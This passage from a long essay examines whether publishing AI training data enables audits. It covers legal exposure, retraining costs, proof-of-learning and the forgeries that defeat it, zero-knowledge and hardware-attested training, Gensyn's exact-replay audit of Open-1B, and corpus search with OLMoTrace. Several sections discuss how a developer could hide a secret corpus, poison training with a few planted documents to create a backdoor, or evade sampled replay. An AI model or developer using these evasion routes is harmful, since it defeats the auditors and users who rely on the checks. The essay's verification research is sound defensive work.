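Publishing a corpus also makes the developer easier to sue. Anyone can search the text for their book or home address, and a match is hard to dispute. Zingg and colleagues point to three American cases as signs that courts may give weight to how open the data was. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court ruled on fair use in June 2025 and approved a class settlement in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled on fair use two days after the *Bartz* fair use ruling. The New York Times's suit against Microsoft, filed in December 2023, is still pending.

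None of the companies in these cases had published its training corpus, so secrecy evidently didn't protect them from being sued. Zingg and colleagues themselves call it naive to assume that unpublished data stays hidden, because researchers have extracted training text from closed models just by querying them. Still, publishing a corpus makes it easier to find a grievance and prove it. That probably matters most to small institutes with no legal department, which train many of the fully open models. Users might also lose access to a model after a lawsuit, and a government that adopts one may draw more attention to its training data.

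Developers have responded by publishing less. NVIDIA, with Nemotron 3, and the Soofi team, which built a German and English model, both released most of their data but not all. Withholding some data lets developers train on material whose owners would never agree to its publication. Text that is already public can also become unavailable, so an audit that was possible at release may be impossible two years later. The books in RedPajama, an early open corpus, are no longer available because of reported copyright infringement, and the licence for the full texts of a Finnish news agency's archive ended in February 2025.

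A model's small size doesn't protect its developer from legal claims over its training data, since a publisher can search a small model's corpus as easily as a large one's. Open licences remove much of the copyright risk, but they reduce the privacy risk less, because an author who licenses a blog post can't waive the privacy of the people mentioned in it.

### How much of this survives at one billion parameters?

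Zingg and colleagues write mostly about frontier models and mention size only in passing, so it is worth asking how their four reasons fare against a model with one or two billion parameters. Cost comes into two of them. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed for training is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling either the model or the corpus doubles the work.

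The figures below give the length of various training runs in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) working for an hour. The smallest run comes from *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the proportions of different sources in a corpus. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Puro-2B at Tsinghua University to show that a laboratory with little money could afford to train one.

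| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test model in *LinMix* | 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 |
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22,514 |
| Open-1B | 1.6 billion | 400 billion | About 32,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | About 1.4 million |
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | About 6 million |

The figures for Open-1B and Olmo 3 are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran, and the Olmo 3 figure includes post-training. The Apertus figure is from Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who say it leaves out failures and other overheads. Their more realistic estimate is about 8.8 million GPU-hours. The chips also differ (Puro-2B used consumer graphics cards), so the comparison is rough.

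Even on the lower figure, repeating Apertus takes almost 190 times as long as repeating Open-1B. A group with one server of eight such GPUs could in principle repeat Open-1B in five and a half months, but would need about 86 years to repeat Apertus. Donaghy and colleagues also slowed Open-1B's training about fivefold to make every step exactly repeatable. An ordinary run of that size should need about 6,400 GPU-hours, which would make the gap wider.

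A small parameter count doesn't guarantee a cheap run. Luo and colleagues put the computing cost of Puro-2B at about $6,900 and estimate that repeating SmolLM3 would cost $719,000. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and trained on about 11 trillion tokens, so by the formula it needed roughly twelve times as much arithmetic. Cheaper chips and more efficient training account for the rest of the difference. A restricted corpus can therefore make an audit cheaper if the restriction also makes the corpus smaller. But outsiders can't repeat a run at any price unless the developer publishes the data. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a third of the figure for Apertus, but OpenAI has not published the data.

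So the objection about reproducibility is much weaker for a small model, although the low cost of retraining alone doesn't remove it. Repeating an ordinary training run is just as inexact at one billion parameters as at seventy billion. Someone who retrains the model can check whether the two versions behave alike, but not whether the developer trained on the published text and nothing else. Open-1B avoids this problem because its developers designed the whole run for exact replay, at some loss of capability. With a tenth of the training tokens of OLMo 2 1B, a comparable Ai2 model, it averaged 25.4 per cent on a set of standard tests where OLMo 2 scored 31.9.

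The low cost of retraining also partly weakens the objection about repairs, since a developer who can retrain for $6,900 can afford to do so whenever someone finds a serious fault. But the developer still has to know which text caused the fault, the new model may misbehave in the same way for other reasons, and people who downloaded the old version still have it.

Misuse depends on what the model can do. Open-1B gets 25.9 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, which is about the same as guessing. It solves 1.5 per cent of the problems in a school mathematics test. Puro-2B scores 57 and 60 per cent on the same two tests, but someone seeking help with a weapon would hardly choose it when they could download a much stronger model. Releasing one more weak model therefore adds little danger. Some harms don't require a capable model, however. Zingg and colleagues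 note that readers can't tell disinformation written by language models from human writing, and an influence campaign can run a small model cheaply on its own machines. The protection that comes from models being weak will also shrink as small models improve. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the average score on eleven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rose from 60.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 69.6 for the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion.

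Legibility hardly improves. Open-1B's corpus has 332.2 million documents, and a reader who would take 204 years to read the German Commons would need about 1,900 years to read it at the same pace. The model has 1.6 billion weights, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. A small model is easier to experiment on, which is a real advantage, but that doesn't make it readable. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that a good enough method for scanning data could change their view and would make published data much more valuable.

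### Seeing and understanding

This last objection predates today's language models. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford questioned the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then hold someone responsible. They pointed out that disclosure can bury important facts under unimportant ones, and that it achieves little where nobody has the power to act on what it reveals. They also thought that inspecting the software misses much of what matters, because an algorithmic system includes the people and institutions that build and use it.

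A citizen who objects to how a public office uses Apertus can download the model's training corpus of fifteen trillion tokens, but can't learn from it why the model gave a particular answer, and the corpus gives them no right of appeal. Openness can also make it harder to assign responsibility. Casper and colleagues observe that an open-weight model often passes through several organisations, sometimes in different countries, each modifying it before handing it on, so it may be unclear who introduced a fault.

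A defender of openness can reply that making the data visible was only meant to be a first step. Most citizens can't read a company's accounts, but they benefit when journalists and rival firms can. Published corpora already work a little like this, since anyone can ask the German Commons team why it kept the video transcripts that were excluded from the Common Pile.

The better reply starts from Ananny and Crawford's own point that people come to understand a complicated system by interacting with it and watching how it responds. Small models with available data allow this. For *LinMix*, researchers trained about 7,000 models of 30 to 100 million parameters on different mixtures of text to learn how each source affected the result. The runs took about 6,600 GPU-hours in total, roughly a thousandth of what Apertus needed. Luo and colleagues trained a model on the same later-stage data in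 two ways, once shuffled and once with the text its suppliers rated highest coming last. The second version, which also averaged the final checkpoints, was still slightly better at school mathematics after both had the same fine-tuning. They could run this comparison only because they had the whole pipeline and not just the weights.

Experiments of this kind need only text that the researchers can obtain, whether or not it is openly licensed, and they are affordable because the models are small. They don't address the other half of Ananny and Crawford's complaint, which is about power. As Zingg and colleagues point out, a closed developer can show its data to a regulator in confidence. A regulator that can impose fines may get more from that access than the public gets from downloading open data, although the public then has to trust the regulator's account of what it saw.

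## Can an outsider verify that the published data produced the model?

Neither a regulator who inspects a corpus in confidence nor a member of the public who downloads one can tell from the text alone that the model learned from it. A developer could publish a clean corpus and train on another. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes a less obvious trick, in which the developer trains first on privately scraped text and then on the declared data. The model would still show every sign of having learned from the declared data. An outsider therefore has to establish both that the developer used the published text and that it used nothing else.

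Disclosing the training data helps an outsider verify that it produced the model, because most of the proposed checks require the data. Open licences make no difference. The size of the model and corpus largely determines how much work the checks take.

### Why retraining gives different weights

Retraining doesn't reproduce the published weights even when the developer is honest, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still changes the last ones.

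Two honest runs of the same training process on different hardware end up with different weights. Training consists largely of very long sums, which a graphics processor splits into thousands of parts. Different processors combine the parts in different orders, which changes how the results are rounded. Donaghy and colleagues list further causes of these differences. Some chips round once after multiplying and adding, while others round after each operation. Apple's graphics processors treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but NVIDIA's normally keep them. Random numbers also differ between platforms that start from the same seed. Small differences carry forward because each training step starts from the weights the last one left. Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic" mode, but it only makes a run repeatable on the same machine.

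### Accepting a near match

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, allows for this noise. The developer saves checkpoints during training. The verifier loads one, repeats the next few steps and accepts the developer's next checkpoint if

d(W′, W) < δ

where W is the developer's set of weights, W′ is the verifier's, d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. The trouble is that a forger can use the tolerance too. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, forged proofs that passed the test for less computing than earlier attacks had needed. They also found that when the verifier saves time by replaying only some of the steps, a forger can influence which ones. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without understanding better how training behaves. Anyone who relies on it has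 to trust that the tolerance is tight enough to stop a forger, and there is no good way to know.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, asked for something stricter, which they named proof-of-training-data: a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints. One of their tests exploits the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a training example x and weights W, they compute

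M(x, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on x

A high M means that the model predicts x better than text it has never seen. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia, a family of open research models, M was on average highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on x, and then declined. If a developer says that the model trained on certain documents between two checkpoints, but M doesn't jump there, the verifier has reason to be suspicious. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million, so smaller models are, if anything, harder to check with this test.

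Choi and colleagues also have the developer fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance, which makes it harder to invent a training history that ends at the right weights. Their checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for a run. But they acknowledge that a check this small will almost certainly miss a false corpus that differs from the real one in only a few places, and a few planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor. Liu and Sharma (2026) add in *Training Witnesses* that evidence that a model learned the declared data doesn't rule out training on extra data. To use the method, the verifier must trust a set of heuristics, and a developer with secrets must trust the verifier.

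### Proving the arithmetic

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, a verifier could check the training without repeating it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data and starting weights that prevents the developer from changing them later. It then expresses each training operation as equations over whole numbers and generates a proof that all the equations hold. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the data or the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to later-stage training, and its procedure includes publishing fingerprints of the dataset and starting model along with the proof. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer, but does have to trust that the cryptography is sound and that the equations describe the right computation.

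Keeping the training data secret limits the proof's use in a data audit. The proof ties the model to a fingerprint of the data. Unless the developer also publishes the matching data, the public learns only that the model came from a fixed corpus it can't read.

Computing time is the larger obstacle. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) described the first such proof for deep learning, and Liu and Sharma report that it takes under a second per training step for a network of 10 million parameters. A later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). For language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports two to four minutes per step for fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. The proof takes about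 a thousand times as long as the training step itself.

An ordinary training run the size of Open-1B's would take about 4,700 GPU-hours at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for standard software on 48 GPUs. If pretraining had the same thousandfold overhead, proving that run would take 4.7 million GPU-hours. The actual figure would probably be higher, because pretraining changes every weight. By comparison, training Apertus, which has more than 40 times as many parameters, took about 6 million GPU-hours.

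Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving much less. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This could be useful for testing a model whose developer won't release the weights. Although the method is named for proof of training, it establishes nothing about which data the developer used.

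### Trusting the chip

Attested training moves the trust to the hardware. The training code runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. In the design Zingg and colleagues describe, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code when it starts and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The code then records fingerprints of the data it reads and the weights it produces. A user compares these fingerprints with the published files, and any substitution shows up as a mismatch.

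Until recently these protected areas were mostly in ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which the protected processor keeps the model, sends the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected GPU and checks a random sample of the results by recomputing them. Newer hardware extends the protection to the GPU itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combination of Intel and NVIDIA chips in which the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both manufacturers' signatures are verified.

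According to Zingg and colleagues, developers have so far demonstrated attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning, though better hardware may soon remove that limit. Users must still trust the chip makers, and trust that nobody has breached the protected area. A government that chose a Swiss model to depend less on American companies might therefore see attested training as little improvement.

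### Repeating the run exactly

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes a form of verifiable training that controls the differences between machines, so that an auditor could re-run the training and expect the same result. The auditor would not need to trust the developer, but would need about as much computing power as the developer. Gensyn's Open-1B, from September 2026, is an attempt to divide that work among many people.

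Gensyn wrote a library called RepOps that performs each sum in one fixed order on every type of hardware. It never merges a multiplication with an addition, and it treats tiny numbers as zero on all hardware, because Apple's chips do. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so splitting the work differently doesn't change the numbers. It computes averages by multiplying instead of dividing, because CPUs and GPUs can round a division differently.

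On most clusters, changing the number of GPUs changes which documents are used in each training step. Open-1B avoids this by using a single stream of text that depends only on the corpus and the seed. Three random-number generators choose the source of the next document, the order of the files and the order of the documents in each file. The software then joins the documents and cuts them into windows of 4,097 tokens. The size of the cluster affects which GPU loads a window, but not which step uses it.

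At every step, the software also computed hashes of the data, the weights, the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) and the state of the optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts them). A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. Gensyn published a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Engineering problems forced the team to complete the run in seven segments. This provided an unplanned test of the method, because each restart repeated some earlier steps and the team could compare their hashes with the originals.

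Suppose an auditor wants to check the first step after checkpoint 50,000. Each step at that stage used 1,152 windows, and the cluster gave each of its 48 GPUs six batches of four windows.

1. The auditor loads the checkpoint, the corpus and Gensyn's audit program on a machine with an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or just an ordinary processor.
2. The program rebuilds the data stream from the seed and finds the 1,152 windows.
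3. It does the work of the first GPU, running six batches through the model and adding up the gradients. It then does the same for the other 47, one after another.
4. It combines the 48 results in the order the cluster used, first among the eight GPUs in each machine and then between machines in a fixed pattern of pairs.
5. It applies the optimiser, computes the hash of the new state and compares it with the published one.

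If the hashes match, the declared step turned the old weights into the new ones. The match must be exact, so a forger has no margin of error to exploit.

### What exact repetition costs

Open-1B, with 1.61 billion parameters, got through its 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Donaghy and colleagues measured how fast the same design trained with their software and with optimised PyTorch, the standard tool. These speeds, in tokens per second, leave out the time for hashing:

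| Software | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) | 42,100 | 217,500 |

The 8-bit version was therefore 5.2 times slower than PyTorch on six machines and 6.8 times slower on one. The gap is narrower on six because the slow network between them slows PyTorch proportionally more. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, roughly a fifth of the total time, and Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of that by hashing on the GPUs.

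Gensyn used 8-bit numbers because exact 16-bit arithmetic was too slow, which made the model somewhat worse. By the end of training, Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit PyTorch model with the same design and data order, which means Open-1B gave the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability on (geometric) average. Most of that gap probably comes from the 8-bit numbers, and faster exact arithmetic might avoid it.

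### How many auditors would it take?

Gensyn published the full state only every 100 steps, so someone checking step 50,037 would have to start at step 50,000 and work forward. A sensible unit of work is therefore a stretch of 100 steps. The run has 810 of these, counting the short one at the end, so a full check would need 810 auditors if each took one stretch.

An auditor with one H100, the type of GPU Gensyn used, would need about 25 hours for each stretch, assuming the GPU works at an eighth of the speed of the eight-GPU machine in the table. Stretches near the end of the run would take about 50 hours, because Gensyn doubled the amount of text per step there. One auditor working alone would need about 880 days for the whole run. Laptops would take far longer. Without someone to assign the stretches, many volunteers would repeat each other's work. If each picked one stretch at random,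 covering the whole run would take about 5,900 volunteers on average.

The share of the training run that auditors replay matters because a dishonest developer may need to falsify only a few steps. If only one stretch of training contains false steps and auditors replay a tenth of the stretches at random, they have a one in ten chance of finding it.

Small size is an advantage here. By the formula C = 6ND, training the larger Apertus 1.0 took about 1,600 times as much arithmetic as training Open-1B. At the same efficiency, checking it this way would take about 1.3 million stretches of work the size of Open-1B's, on machines with enough memory for a much larger model. Apertus's developers also didn't design its training run to be replayed exactly, and neither did Ai2 with Olmo. Outsiders can approximately repeat parts of those runs, but they still mostly have to trust the developers that the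 published data produced the weights.

### A larger model, checked by sampling

Liu and Sharma have applied a less compute-intensive method to a slightly larger model, with 2.02 billion parameters. During training, their software records a compressed sketch of the weights in a signed log after every step, and replays about 1 per cent of the steps, chosen at random. The sketches make it hard to alter the weights between steps without leaving a trace. Training took at most 19 per cent longer than normal and used at most 11 per cent more memory. However, they measured these increases over 100 million tokens, a four-thousandth of what Open-1B trained on.

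Their method caught nearly every attack that added, removed or swapped enough data to poison a model, at the levels earlier research had found effective. The attacks in those tests were spread evenly over training. If replay alone has to catch m false steps, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^m

which is 95 per cent for 300 false steps but only 1 per cent for one. An attacker who could pack the planted text into a handful of steps would have much better odds. The practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computer, and the verifier has to trust that the developer can't tamper with it. With Open-1B, a sceptic can replay the suspicious step at home.

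### What a verified run leaves open

That sceptic would still depend on Gensyn, the company whose work is being checked. Anyone can run the audit program, but the comparison requires RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library. An independent library that followed the same rules and produced the same hashes would settle most doubts about this.

The audit also covers only pretraining. To make an assistant built from Open-1B auditable in the same way, its developers would have to make the later training stages repeatable too. Reinforcement learning would be the hardest, because an auditor would have to reproduce the text the model generated during training as well as the training itself.

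Even a complete audit would prove only which text the developer used and what the developer did with it. The auditor would still have to work out what the model learned from that text, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". If a stranger planted a poisoned page on the web and it got into one of Open-1B's sources, every step that used the page would pass the audit. Gensyn left most of the filtering to the people who built those sources, and the audit starts after that filtering.

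A developer could also manipulate the order of the data while following its published procedure exactly. Zingg and colleagues suggest that developers first publish a fingerprint of the corpus, then let a public source of random numbers decide which data to use and in what order. Gensyn chose its own seed, but it chose 42, which is so conventional that it leaves little room for suspicion.

Exact verification rules out a secret second corpus, at least for the training steps that people have replayed. If someone later finds a backdoor in such a model, investigators will know that the cause is in files they already have.

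### Text written by undisclosed models

Those files may contain text written by another model. Zingg and colleagues give two examples from releases they count as fully open. The mathematics and coding data for the later training of NVIDIA's Nemotron consists largely of answers written by language models. Apertus's alignment stage also uses model-written answers. A perfect audit of either training run would confirm that the developer used these texts, but it couldn't show what data the models that wrote them were trained on.

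Training on text generated by another model undermines several of the assurances that documented data is meant to give. A developer may have the right to use every text it collected, yet be unable to confirm the same about the other model's training data. A generated answer may paraphrase a test question or a copyrighted article that only the other model was trained on, and a search of the published corpus for the original wording could miss it. A model can also pick up traits from the model that wrote its training text. These problems don't depend on the size of the new model, though smaller developers may be more exposed because generated text is an easy way to make up for a shortage of human writing.

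Developers could at least prove which model generated a text. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that proves the output of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens a second on one H100. At that rate, a billion tokens would take about seven months on one GPU, or a week on 30. But Google hasn't disclosed Gemma 4's training data, so the proof would trace the text only as far as Gemma. To trace it further, a developer would have to generate the text with a model whose training data is public and that wasn't trained on a closed model's output.

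## Finding training text that matches an output

The simplest way to connect a model's answer to its training data is to search the corpus for the answer's words. The search has to cover the whole corpus to show that a phrase was absent, so outsiders depend on the developer having disclosed the data. The data's licensing doesn't affect the search, and neither does the model's parameter count, because the search doesn't use the model.

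*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the first tool to match a model's output to text in a training corpus of several trillion tokens while the user waits. Ai2 (2025) added it to its online Playground that April. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining to post-training. In tests on answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds.

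### A sorted index

Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every phrase would take far too long. OLMoTrace instead uses infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built around a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the text. Suppose the whole corpus is "the dog saw the cat". It has five suffixes, which go in alphabetical order:

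| Place in the order | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 5 |
| 2 | dog saw the cat | 2 |
| 3 | saw the cat | 3 |
| 4 | the cat | 4 |
| 5 | the dog saw the cat | 1 |

The suffix array is the last column: 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are always next to each other. For example, "the" begins the fourth and fifth suffixes in the sorted list, so it occurs twice. To count a phrase, the computer only has to find the first and last suffixes that begin with it. It finds each by checking the middle of the list, working out which half to search, and repeating the process on that half. This takes about log₂ N steps for a list of N entries, or about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. Doubling the corpus adds one step.

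The order also helps find partial matches. "The dog slept" isn't in the corpus, but it would come just after "the dog saw the cat". The suffix that shares the longest opening with a phrase is always next to the place where the phrase would go, so one search finds the longest match, "the dog". OLMoTrace runs this search from each token of the answer. An answer of 458 tokens therefore takes 458 searches, compared with about 105,000 to check every possible stretch of the answer.

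### From an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace then goes through five steps:

1. It finds the maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus and don't lie inside a longer match. A span can't start or end partway through a word, or run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It gives each span a score, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where pᵢ is the share of the corpus made up by the span's i-th token. It keeps the lowest-scoring spans, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Four tokens that each make up 1 per cent of the corpus score 10⁻⁸. A two-token name whose tokens are each one in a million scores 10⁻¹², so the name ranks ahead although it is shorter.
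3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that rewards words shared with the user's question and the model's answer, especially rare ones. Colours show the user which documents scored high, medium or low.

A human expert rated the relevance of the top five documents for each of 98 conversations, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the same results 1.73 and 1.28, and its ratings mostly agreed with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73). Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the tool, and the GPT-4o averages rose to 1.82 and 1.50. GPT-4o still rated only 63 per cent of the first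 documents as relevant. The expert rated only the earlier version, so only GPT-4o's ratings show the improvement, and they are weaker evidence because they also guided the tuning.

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked Olmo 3-Think to write his conference biography. In its reasoning, the model wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere who now works at Anthropic. OLMoTrace returned documents that had nothing to do with him but shared stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". An invented fact may have no source in the training data. This is a problem because invented facts are among the things an auditor would most like to trace.

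### What the tools cover for Olmo 3 and Apertus

Willison's test shows that OLMoTrace works with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3-Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Ettinger and colleagues write that people can also trace this reasoning back to the training data. But the relevance ratings predate Olmo 3, so they don't show how well OLMoTrace traces reasoning. A match may also lead only to text that another model wrote, and an index can't include reinforcement-learning transcripts that nobody saved.

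Researchers who want to run thousands of searches need to send them from a program instead of clicking a button in the Playground. The manual for infini-gram's public search service, *API Endpoint*, lists indexes for OLMo 2 and for older corpora such as the Pile, but none for Olmo 3. Ai2 has published Olmo 3's training data, so another group could build an index.

Apertus has a partial equivalent. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes a pilot index of 1.5 terabytes of text in four languages. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger one, which covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus 1.0. Building it with Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine, took less than 0.1 per cent of the computing used to train the models. The index can find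 a phrase even when an extra word or two separates its terms, which is harder with infini-gram. But it covers only pretraining sources and predates the data added for Apertus 1.5. Auditors also have to think of the search terms themselves, whereas OLMoTrace starts from the model's answer.

Dangerous passages are hard to find by searching training data for keywords. One team searched for terms from lists of abusive words and of chemicals linked to weapons, and one list got more than 1.2 billion hits in English alone. Many of the most common terms were everyday words about sex or death, and the most frequent chemicals were well-known compounds such as glycerine. Someone would have to read the passages to learn whether any were dangerous.

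### Was a test question in the training data?

An auditor who wants to know whether a hard mathematics problem that a model solved was in its training data should search for the question rather than for lines of the model's working. Liu and colleagues give an example from AIME 2024, an American school competition. OLMo solved a problem about combinations, and OLMoTrace found one line of its working, 10!/(4!(10−4)!) = 210, in the post-training data. Anyone who counts the ways of choosing four things from ten could write that line, so the match doesn't show that the problem was in the data.

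A sensible procedure comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*. The auditor cuts the question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last, and calculates

η = pieces found in the corpus / all pieces

If 36 of a question's 40 pieces appear in the corpus, η is 0.9. Xu, Liu and colleagues call a question "dirty" if η is 0.8 or above, "suspicious" if it is from 0.2 up to 0.8, and "clean" if it is below 0.2. The auditor then reads the matching documents to see whether they include the answer and whether the match is just a coincidence. For example, the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also appeared in an unrelated page of dialogue.

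None of the 30 AIME 2024 problems was dirty in two corpora collected before the competition, but three were dirty in a web crawl from January 2025. In the larger of the older corpora, 27.7 per cent of sampled questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, were dirty, and most dirty questions in that corpus came with their answers. A developer who trains on such text can't assume that a high score reflects the model's ability.

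Using the same kind of check, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Ai2, which developed the model, reports scores on ZebraLogic. This is a good example of the value of disclosure, because outsiders found a mistake that Ai2 had missed and has since fixed.

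Finding no match is much weaker evidence that a model wasn't trained on something, because the training data may contain it in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training examples that set the same task in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in a harder set from the competition site CodeForces. Ai2's own filter would have removed 5.8 per cent of the duplicates they found for CodeForces and 0.1 per cent of those for MBPP. Reworded examples can still raise test scores. When the team fine-tuned models on data that included reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, at about the rate they estimated for real training data, scores on the test's other questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

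### Why a match doesn't show a cause

A match is enough to answer some audit questions, such as whether the corpus contains a test question, a copyrighted article or a home address. It does not show why a model wrote something. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as having caused the output, or even as evidence that it is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, likewise treats OLMoTrace more as a retrieval tool than as a way of measuring influence. Ai2 was therefore wrong to promise, in the Olmo 3 announcement quoted by Willison, that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

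One reason is that texts often share phrases. In their earlier work on infini-gram, Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents with 360 billion tokens from the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily. At half of the positions or more, at least the previous six tokens occurred word for word somewhere in the Pile. The writers were using common phrases, not copying from the Pile, and a model's phrases can match for the same reason.

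Exact search also misses influence that leaves no shared wording. A model might closely paraphrase an article, or learn to flatter users from thousands of conversations that share no sentences. Even small changes to code can break a match. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments of known programs, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and used OLMoTrace to search for the originals. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the true source, so a source ranked first scored 1 and a source ranked second scored 0.5. The average for 60-token fragments was 0.44. Each new name splits a long match into shorter ones, which also occur in many other programs.

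### What a smaller corpus changes

A smaller corpus mainly saves storage. Infini-gram needs 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for OLMo 2's data, and Ai2 keeps the index on 40 terabytes of fast disks. For Open-1B's 400 billion tokens it would need about 3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. The choice of index matters as well:

| Index | Text covered | Size of index | What it can find |
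|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens | 10 terabytes | Exact matches |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Exact matches, more slowly |
| Elasticsearch (Apertus) | 8.6 trillion tokens | About 23 terabytes | Phrases, with gaps or spelling variants |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 1.4 trillion tokens | 21.6 terabytes | Phrases with similar, extra or missing words |

The last of these comes from *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026). It would treat "gold medal" and "bronze medals" as a fairly close match. It typically answers within 0.3 seconds and finds test questions that exact search misses, but it compares phrases and can't find the same idea in a different form.

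A small corpus would help most with searching by meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar numbers, and then used other models to judge the closest pairs. The first stage alone took about two days on eight H100 processors for 260 gigabytes of text, which included all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1 per cent of its pretraining data. This work grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, so the Common Pile's 8 terabytes would take about 12,000 GPU-hours. A university could manage that, but a corpus ten times the size would be a serious expense.

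A small corpus should also produce fewer chance matches, and it leaves fewer documents to read. But even in a small corpus, a matching document may not have caused the output. Gurioli and colleagues ran their test on only 100,000 pieces of code, and OLMoTrace still often failed to rank the true source first. Even when it finds the source, the model might have written the same thing without it. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the document and retrain the model, or estimate what would happen.

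## Estimating which training examples caused a behaviour

Retraining without a document gives a direct measure of its effect, which Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, write as a difference in loss. Let L(x; S) be the loss on an output x of a model trained on the corpus S. Then for a document z,

leave-one-out effect of z = L(x; S) − L(x; S without z)

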